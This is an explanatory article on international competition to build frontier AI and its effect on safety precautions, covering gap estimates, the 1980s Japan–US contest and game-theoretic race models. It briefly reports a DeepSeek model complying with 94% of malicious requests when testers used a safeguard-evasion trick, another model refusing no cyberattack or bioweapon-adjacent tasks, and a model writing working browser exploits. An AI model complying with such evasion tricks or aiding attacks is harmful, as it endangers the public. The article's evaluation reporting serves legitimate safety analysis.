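# Competition between the United States, Japan and other states to build advanced AI, and its effect on safety precautions

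## Who is competing to build advanced AI, and what are the safety precautions at stake?

Several states, chiefly the United States and China, are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because their governments expect it to bring wealth and military power. They compete mostly through private companies, which train nearly all of the strongest systems. Governments fund, buy from and regulate these companies, and try to hold back foreign ones. Many researchers argue that this rivalry makes AI more dangerous because a developer that fears a foreign competitor may shorten its tests or release a system before anyone understands it well. Others doubt this, and some think a secure lead gives a country time to be careful.

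The contest centres on frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. In 2026 these are large neural networks that learn from text, images and computer code, and can write software, carry out research tasks and find security holes in other programs. People worry about this last skill because it can help attackers as well as defenders. *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China by the American company Anthropic, says that with access to Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. In October *Open-weight models*, a collection of results from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported that a Chinese model, GLM 5.3, had produced working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that were public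 but had not yet reached users.

### Who is ahead

American companies lead, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. Chinese companies come next. Many of their best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of such models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the top four places to the Chinese developers Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

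*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), is the most recent measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was almost twice as many days behind.

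Others have measured the gap differently. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on a DeepSeek model. Stanford HAI, a university institute, compared the scores of the two countries' best models in its *2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

| Source | Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
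| Stanford HAI | Top American and top Chinese model, by score | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattack skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
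| Raschka | Amazon Ergo and closed models, general ability | December 3, 2026 | 177 days |

Some of the estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A lag in days grows while the trailing lab prepares its next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind within a month, although it had not become any worse. A gap in score does not show how long it would take to close. Stanford HAI described its 2.7% gap as having "effectively closed", but CAISI found a lag of eight months a few weeks later. Anthropic observes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed, so the lag of open-weight models may overstate how far behind China is. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

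Estimates also differ on whether the gap is shrinking. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, an analysis in the newsletter Interconnects, judged that the gap had narrowed from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a similar narrowing in cyber skills, with recent open models trailing by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. But Epoch AI put the general lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. A fair reading for December 2026 is a lag of three or four months in general ability and around half a year in cyberattack skills.

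Few notable AI models come from outside the United States and China. Of the notable models of 2025, Stanford HAI counted 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Europe's main contender is the French company Mistral, which sells to European firms that prefer not to share their data with American companies. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) lists it alongside Canada's Cohere and developers in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Jiji Press reported in November 2026 that Japan was about to declare the aim of becoming the leading AI nation after the United States and China, which would put it in third place. South Korea also wants to be in the top three, and its parliament has just approved a record AI budget for the purpose, as 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* reported.

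### What the precautions cost

A safety precaution is anything that a developer or state does to lower the chance of harm and that takes extra time or money. The definition includes the extra time or money because competitors would otherwise have no reason to drop a precaution.

Testing before release costs mainly calendar time. Specialists try to make the model do dangerous things, such as attack a computer network or help with a biological weapon, and they need both computing power and weeks in which nobody ships the product. Suppose that a leader is 93 days ahead and spends 30 of them on tests that its rival skips. It has given up about a third of its lead. The time can be very short in practice. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*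 (2026). That left outside testers eleven days before a step that nobody can reverse. (They found the model well below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks.)

Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. This work need not delay anything unless a company waits for the results, but it uses researchers and computing power that could have gone into a more capable model. Computing power is what frontier developers can least spare. A company can easily cut back safety research without announcing it, by giving the next batch of chips to another team.

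Securing a model means protecting its weights, the trained parameters, from theft. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Good security takes money and staff, and it slows daily work because the company's own researchers lose easy access to the model. National rivalry may well strengthen this precaution, since whoever is ahead has a selfish reason to keep the weights from foreign spies. An open-weight developer gives up this precaution and most control over later misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no lab can enforce a safeguard once the weights are public.

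Release thresholds are potentially the most expensive precaution. A developer commits in advance to hold back any model that reaches some dangerous ability until certain safeguards work. If a finished model crosses the threshold, the developer forgoes the revenue from a product it has already paid for. Some versions are milder. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their software.

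Outside audits let people who do not work for the developer check its tests and claims. They take up staff time, expose trade secrets, and may produce embarrassing results. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, repeated the figure. Developers of open-weight models can only partly control this risk of embarrassment, because anyone can download and audit the models without asking. The nonprofit SaferAI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given on cyberattacks and dual-use biology (research with both civilian and military uses).

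Cutting corners means taking fewer precautions than a developer would have taken without a rival. This is hard to observe because nobody can see what the developer would have done without one. Anthropic also reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, but this does not show whether the other ten would have published results if OpenAI had never existed. They might have lacked the staff, or had no customers who cared. A company that doubles its safety team is still cutting corners if it would have tripled the team without a competitor, while dropping a useless test does not count as cutting corners. Developers also make most of these decisions in private, which helps explain why the argument over racing has relied so heavily on formal models and laboratory experiments, where a researcher can remove the rival and watch what changes.

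### National and commercial rivalry

Even when a competitor clearly caused a developer to hurry, it matters whether the rivalry was national or commercial. National rivalry is competition between states for power or security, while commercial rivalry is competition between companies for customers and investment, often within one country. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are commercial rivals and would remain so if China stopped developing AI.

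The nearest competitor to each leading American company has usually been another American company. In Epoch AI's index for the spring of 2026, OpenAI's best model scored about 159, Google's and Anthropic's scored between 156 and 157, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored just under 152. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. If OpenAI rushed a release that April, competition from Google and Anthropic was at least as likely a cause as competition from China. A company has some reason to blame China anyway, because fear of losing to another country is a more respectable excuse than fear of losing customers.

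The two kinds of rivalry can also conflict. Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of companies' use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in early 2025, and for 63% in the first week of July 2026. The figures come from an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reported in Japanese in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026). Later in July, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. American industry objected. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies signed it within the week. Google and OpenAI, which compete with the Chinese models, waited a day and then signed too.

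Congress can impose the same testing rule on OpenAI and Google, so neither loses ground to the other by obeying it. No legislature can impose one on both OpenAI and Moonshot, so a shared rule would take an agreement between governments and a way for each to check that the other was keeping it.

### How a state's rivalry reaches a company

Competition between governments can affect safety precautions only by changing what AI developers do, and it might do so in several ways.

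The plainest way states compete is by funding their companies. China backs Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, @IT reports. South Korea's science ministry will start a programme in March 2027 to build a frontier model, with 4.7 trillion won of state investment, according to Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. The stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won will go to 10,000 Nvidia chips and 800 billion to training data. This leaves no separate state allocation for testing or safety research, although the companies must match the state's money and could spend some of theirs on it. An older Korean programme makes domestic companies compete with each other by eliminating teams. Three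 remain, and the government expects to keep two in February, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

Military contracts also bring in revenue, from a customer that compares itself with foreign armies. Anthropic writes that China's military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Such contracts could weaken or strengthen safety precautions, because an army wants its weapons quickly but also wants them to work and to stay secret.

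Governments may also loosen their rules to avoid burdening their own developers, or tighten them against foreign ones, as the White House threatened to do in July. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, the United States moved toward deregulation, while the European Union's first prohibitions on certain uses of AI took effect and Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed AI laws. All of these states face the same foreign competitors, so rivalry alone cannot explain why their policies differed.

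The United States tries to hold back Chinese AI companies by restricting sales to China of its most advanced chips and the machines that make them. People disagree about whether protecting the US lead in this way results in any more caution.

Talk of a race is the last way competition can affect safety precautions. Strictly, a race is a competition in which arriving first is worth much more than arriving second, so speed is rewarded. It is far from obvious that AI development is one. Anthropic objects to the word because there may be no finish line, but it warns in the same paper that a neck-and-neck contest with China would press companies to release models faster with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic would also gain commercially from the curbs on Chinese labs that it recommends. Managers and officials who believe they are in a race may act as if they are,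 even if they are wrong. They act on the gap they believe exists, and published estimates of it range from "effectively closed" to eight months.

The question is therefore whether developers and officials take fewer precautions than they otherwise would when a foreign rival draws closer, or when governments begin to treat AI as a contest between states. Evidence that they do would be precautions that shrink after a foreign advance, and shrink most among those with the most to lose from it, or records of decisions in which the foreign rival was the deciding factor. Evidence against the claim would be precautions that hold steady or grow as the gap narrows, or developers cutting them just as readily when their only serious competitor is domestic.

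## What happened when Japan and the United States competed over AI in the 1980s?

The first contest between governments over AI began in October 1981, when Japan announced a project to build computers that would reason with knowledge as well as store data and calculate. The United States responded with Strategic Computing, a military research programme that spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Neither country built the thinking machine it had promised. Because the contest is long over, we can compare what Americans feared about Japan with what Japan was actually doing.

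### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Project in April 1982. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, the ministry chose the name to suggest creative technology that was pioneering by international standards. Japan had become a leading maker of cars and memory chips, but many people, including many Japanese, thought the country relied too much on imported science.

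There was also a commercial reason. Gaines argued at the time, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, that chip makers would soon produce more than offices and laboratories could use, that only households could absorb the surplus, and that households would want computers that understood speech and pictures. The aims were civilian, as one would expect given that Japanese researchers had largely refused military work since the Second World War.

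A new institute, ICOT, ran the research with about 40 engineers, all under 35, on three-year loans from Japanese computer companies. It made the unusual choice to base its work on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. An ordinary program instead lists instructions for the computer to carry out in order. Given a list of everybody's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, a computer using logic programming can find all the grandparents without being told how to search. Each deduction is called an inference. Hard problems need enormous numbers of inferences, but many can be made at the same time, so ICOT planned machines with many processors working in parallel. Its first machine was to make 30,000 inferences a second by the end of 1983, and the parallel machines were eventually to reach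 a billion.

ICOT first showed its hardware in the United States in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* described a machine the size of two refrigerators, with 16 processors. A 64-processor version was too heavy to bring from Japan, and the project had originally promised 1,000 processors. The machine did not talk, and the project's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they once expected. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the project, said parallel processing was now the main goal.

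By the project's end in 1992, ICOT had built five models of its parallel machine, one of them with 512 processors. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Foreign experts who evaluated it were more favorable than the press. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the original plan, because it had brought Japan's experts to agree on where computing was going. The New York Times, in an article quoted by Watkins, called the project Japan's lost generation but credited it with training hundreds and perhaps thousands of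 engineers. The project did reasonably well at engineering but failed to achieve its goals for machine intelligence.

### Alarm abroad

The announcement shocked Western computer scientists, partly because AI had little standing in their own countries and a government with Japan's industrial record was now putting it at the centre of a national plan. Some of the alarm came from confusing the Fifth Generation with a separate project, funded by the same ministry, to build very fast conventional supercomputers. The supercomputer project did threaten an established American market, and Gaines complained that much of the press had conflated the two. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times was still describing the Fifth Generation as a multibillion-dollar effort, several times its actual cost.

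The American AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck did most to spread the alarm. Their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983) predicted that Japan would largely succeed and that the United States would fall behind in computing unless it organised a similar effort. Feigenbaum knew the Japanese researchers well. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's research agency, had long funded him. When he testified to Congress, he recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond.

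John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was much less worried. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he pointed out that a project with 40 people was a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. He expected the parallel logic machines to work, since building them was straightforward engineering. But the larger goals, such as common sense, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense, his own field, and found that nobody was. He also mocked the idea that only one country's computer industry could survive the competition.

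McCarthy also warned against copying the Apollo programme, which had put Americans on the moon by following a precise plan and cutting everything outside it. He thought this approach would be disastrous in AI, because nobody could tell which research would turn out to matter. He preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for funds. He added that if the United States matched Japan's 40 engineers according to what its universities produced, it would send 20 engineers and 20 lawyers.

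Governments and companies responded anyway. *Project START*, an article in the journal of the main American computing society, lists three programmes that emerged in response to "Japan's challenge": Alvey in Britain, ESPRIT in Europe and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a private consortium in the United States. William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called 18 industry leaders together in early 1982, and 19 companies had joined MCC by the time it opened in September 1983. They pooled researchers who would otherwise have competed, and the companies that funded a project had exclusive use of its patents for three years. Members invested about $300 million over eight years.

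Many of MCC's founders did not want government money because of the red tape. They did need protection from antitrust law, which can treat cooperation between competitors as a conspiracy, and Congress reduced that risk in 1984. Fear of a foreign rival had made American firms more willing to cooperate, at least those that joined. IBM and AT&T, which had recently faced antitrust cases of their own, did not join.

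### Strategic Computing

The largest American response came from DARPA. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the agency commissioned and then stopped funding, traces it to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn believed that chips, computer architecture and AI software were all ready for rapid progress, and that developing them together in one programme might produce intelligent machines. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its own plans.

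In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn justified the cost by competition with Japan, noting that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on the relevant AI technology. In the next draft, eight months later, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the threat, but the three fields of research were the same.

Cooper did not think the Fifth Generation was a major danger. He and Kahn went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted he had made the trip partly to gather material for Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told the historians. The tactic worked very well. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and recommended giving it substantially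 more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

Some of the alarm about Japan was sincere. Michael Dertouzos, who headed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that Japan would take American ideas to market first, and wrote to the presidents of computer companies to say so. Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was worried too. But Kahn's technical hopes and President Reagan's military build-up would have existed without Japan. The Japanese threat probably did more to make the programme easy to fund than to make people want it.

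Congress also wanted to know what it was buying. Kahn would have preferred to fund the underlying research and let uses follow, but Cooper insisted on military products with dates attached. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that went to Congress, therefore promised something to each of the armed services:

- **An autonomous land vehicle** for the Army, which would drive itself up to 50 kilometres across country, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back.
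- **A pilot's associate** for the Air Force, which would talk with the pilot, watch over the aircraft's systems and help with tactics.
- **A battle management system** for the Navy, which would estimate where enemy forces were, propose strikes, simulate their results and explain its reasoning to the commander.

All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A typical expert system of 1983 had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The vehicle needed about 6,500 rules and had to apply 7,000 a second, while also interpreting what its cameras saw. Kahn's staff had asked leading researchers to be ambitious and realistic in forecasting such advances. *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, supported the programme, but two members of the panel dissented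 in part. One of them, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, thought the programme favoured glamorous and speculative work over work that could be done, and feared that it would waste a generation of bright young scientists.

Brooks was largely right about the AI. Computers became much faster, but expert systems never became general enough to run the three applications as planned. Kahn and Cooper left in 1985, and each new manager had a different idea of how the parts should fit together. Then a deficit-reduction law cut the budget. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, saw little promise in expert systems and withdrew money from AI. His successors restored some of it for more modest tools. The most successful of these, a program for planning military transport, helped move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990.

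Parallel computing prospered. Stephen Squires, who managed the hardware research, gave up on machine intelligence and pursued speed for its own sake, and a new federal programme for high-performance computing took over that work from 1991. Like the Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing had set out to build intelligent machines but ended up producing parallel ones. Government auditors criticised DARPA in May 1993 for favouring two suppliers and neglecting software. Strategic Computing ended quietly the following month, having spent $1,000,417,775.68.

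### Objections to AI in weapons

The best-organised critics of Strategic Computing were American computer scientists. In October 1981, the month of Japan's announcement, researchers at a Xerox laboratory in California started a mailing list about the danger of nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which had about 3,100 members at its peak. They worried about the rivalry with the Soviet Union, not the one with Japan. In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020), a history of the group, Finn and DuPont show that CPSR relied mainly on technical arguments because its members could speak about the limits of computers with more authority than other opponents of nuclear weapons.

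DARPA and its critics agreed that existing computers could fail in situations their designers had not foreseen. The agency's plan described a radar, used in a recent war, that was supposed to track enemy aircraft automatically. The enemy sent planes in groups of four, which split up as they came over the horizon, and the radar lost all of them. Programmers at home needed several days to write a solution and fly it out. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed more intelligent computers, which could adapt to surprises. But three of CPSR's leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984 that an AI system is still a computer system and may also behave wrongly in unforeseen situations. They concluded that nobody should rely on one for a decision where failure could be catastrophic.

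DARPA's Strategic Computing plan said that defenders against nuclear missiles would have so little time that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, to stop Soviet missiles in flight. Many people thought Strategic Computing was part of it, though Roland and Shiman found no evidence that it was. When two senators asked Cooper whether the president would have time to approve the firing of defensive weapons in space, he dismissed the question as hypothetical. One of them, Joseph Biden, told him that he did not want the missile programme in the hands of "a man like you."

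In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from the official panel advising on Star Wars computing. He had no general objection to military work, which made him a useful ally. *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985) explains why he believed the system would not achieve its goals. CPSR stressed the related problem that nobody could test such a system under real conditions before it was needed. A hidden error might let missiles through or start a war by mistake.

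These objections had little effect on Strategic Computing. Congress kept funding it, and most computer scientists were glad of the money. Roland and Shiman even report that CPSR's opposition raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon, because the officers hoped to get roughly what the critics called killer robots. Cooper and DeLauer did move the missile defence work out of DARPA, because they thought it would fail and take money from better projects. Their reasoning was close to the critics' technical view, but the critics' campaign had no obvious influence on the decision.

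CPSR had more success against the FBI. When the bureau wanted to expand its national crime database, the group argued that the system would invade privacy and was so unreliable that it might implicate innocent people. According to Finn and DuPont, the FBI dropped the plan because of this analysis. The argument about reliability may have succeeded partly because there was no foreign rival to invoke against it, but the database was also a smaller project, and its likely victims were American citizens.

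### Threat perception and accidents

Congress overestimated Japan, but the people who ran Strategic Computing mostly did not. Cooper and Kahn had better information and gained by sustaining fear of Japan. Feigenbaum and other researchers also stood to gain, whatever they sincerely believed. A formal model can miss these incentives if it treats overestimating a rival as a mistake that better information would correct. Good intelligence about a competitor may do little to calm a contest if the public gets it from people whose budgets depend on the threat.

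Relative spending also differed greatly from Kahn's forecast. Strategic Computing alone cost about 2.4 times as much as the Fifth Generation, although neither figure covers all of its country's spending on computing. Roland and Shiman judge that the American lead in AI and software grew over the decade. They credit Strategic Computing only in part, because many other American programmes and companies contributed and Japan had chosen a poor path before the Americans responded.

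The United States responded to Japan's civilian project with a military one, more because of American institutions than because of anything Japan did. McCarthy noted that until the early 1980s the federal government had provided virtually all the money for basic computing research. DARPA was an experienced funder with a good reputation in Congress, but it had to justify large sums by their value to the armed forces. Worry about losing markets to an ally therefore helped secure funding for plans to build robot vehicles and automate battle planning. Americans also worried that their weapons might come to depend on Japanese chips. But losing to Japan never meant being conquered, so the two countries could be fairly open with each other. ICOT published its results in research journals, and the American and Japanese governments jointly sponsored the conference where it showed its machine in 1989.

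The case is much weaker evidence about accidents, because nobody had much occasion to cut corners. The precaution that CPSR cared about most was keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions, and no system from either country came close to replacing them. Engineers designed some later tools to work alongside a human specialist because the technology had failed in more ambitious attempts to do without one. Officials never had to decide how far to trust expert systems that performed as promised while believing that a rival was close behind, so the 1980s don't show what they would have chosen.

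## Why would a race lead developers to take fewer precautions?

The usual argument is that precautions take time. If the winner of a race gets much more than the runner-up, and a disaster would hurt both whoever caused it, each developer has a reason to take a little less care than it would like. Its rivals then have a reason to do the same, and they may all end up running a risk they didn't want. Officials in the 1980s never got far enough with AI to face this choice, so researchers have studied it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

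*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and several later models extend it or change its assumptions.

### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish, so their precautions make no difference.

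Subtracting safety from capability means every precaution slows a team down. How much this matters depends on μ. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities will usually differ by several points, and a team gains only one point by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.1, the team that takes the fewest precautions almost always wins.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Compared with winning, losing to a rival lowers a team's payoff by e and a disaster lowers it by 1, so at an enmity of 0.1 a disaster is ten times as bad as losing.

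The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions in response to the others. The level of precaution at the equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has one chance in n of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the team gets s on average when it wins and s(1 − e) when a rival does. So the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. It also makes the team's own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team would have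 won anyway, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ/(en)

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's. A strong team can afford more safety. A weak team rarely wins, so it seldom has to live with the risk it takes, and it cuts more. Balancing gain against cost as before gives:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

If everyone knows everyone's capability, all that matters is the top team's lead over the runner-up, Δ (delta). The runner-up can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. It would then get about s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up does not bother to overtake, which is where the two amounts are equal:

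s = Δ/e

Each formula caps safety at 1. In this last case, a leader with a capability of 0.7 facing a rival with 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1, which gives it an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.4.

### What drives the risk

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of a disaster. With μ = 1, the formulas give these results:

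| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The useful part of these percentages is how they change. They are not forecasts, because capability has no natural unit and nobody knows what μ would be for real AI.

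With two ignorant teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would win half the time without any disaster and could expect 0.5. But without an agreement they would not keep to full precautions, because either team could gain by cutting its own a little. This is the core of the argument that races are dangerous, and it holds even when both teams reason well and judge the danger correctly. Halving enmity halves what a team gains by winning rather than losing. In this example, that is just enough to make full precautions worthwhile, so the risk falls from 50% to zero.

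Learning its own capability is dangerous partly because a weak team will cut corners, but that is only part of the reason, since weak teams usually lose. Stronger teams also use part of their advantage to be safer, which brings the teams' scores closer together. With two teams and an enmity of 1, capabilities between 0 and 1 become scores between 0 and 0.5. A team that cuts safety slightly therefore overtakes twice as many possible rivals as it would if all teams chose the same safety level. As a result, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.5, and the average winner, with a capability of two thirds, chooses one third.

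Knowing a rival's capability as well as its own can make a team either more or less careful. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader who knows it is more than 0.5 ahead can take full precautions, and a lead that large occurs in a quarter of two-team races. A leader that cannot see its rival's capability never feels secure enough to do this, so making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. At an enmity of 1, making them public doesn't change the average risk if μ is 1, but raises it when capability matters more. With μ = 5, the risk is about 5% if each team knows only its own capability and 19% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions when it is weak, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. When everything is public, two strong teams will also take fewer precautions if their capabilities are close.

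Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. It is an information hazard, meaning that true knowledge does harm. In their model, it is safest for nobody to know anything, although this is hard to turn into a policy.

Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. More teams also tend to leave a smaller gap between the best two. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal (μ = 5). With an enmity of 0.5, the risk is then 3% for two teams but about 1% for five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to want to take fewer precautions.

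*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors, using a model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects the result to be bad for itself.

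### When luck matters

The highest score always wins in Armstrong's model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states for a powerful military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the chance that state 1 wins is:

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

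The number m measures decisiveness, or how reliably a small advantage wins the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. If the outcome depends almost entirely on luck, dropping a precaution barely raises a state's chance of winning, so both states take full care. But when even a tiny lead is decisive, a state may be able to win by dropping its last precaution.

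Luck also removes much of the danger of too much information. In an example with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer below that. Two states that discover they are level will cut corners only if a small lead is worth having, so they quickly become more careful as luck becomes more important. Under secrecy, weak states take risks because they suspect they are behind, and they change their behaviour more slowly. Knowing no state's capability, even one's own, is still never more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

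They conclude that openness is better early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is better near the end. This advice would be hard to follow because nobody can measure m. They suggest judging it from how confident people are about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough that the Americans could accurately forecast how long a bomb would take. But confident people can be wrong, and people who want funding have reasons to sound confident.

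Knowing a rival's progress is also different from having its results. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that publish every discovery immediately. In the model, no company can get ahead, so they have no reason to race and slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Gan notes that real openness falls well short of this, since companies publish late and keep some research private. Publishing also gives the results to foreign rivals, which a government in a national race wants to avoid.

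Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since the loser may have tested dangerous prototypes. Consider the two-team example where neither team knows its own or its rival's capability and the highest score always wins. If both states' precautions count equally, whoever wins, the risk rises from 50% to 75% at an enmity of 1, and from zero to 25% at an enmity of 0.5. Precautions still slow a state down just as much, but half their benefit now comes when its rival wins, and a state that regards that outcome as a disaster in itself gains nothing by making it safe.

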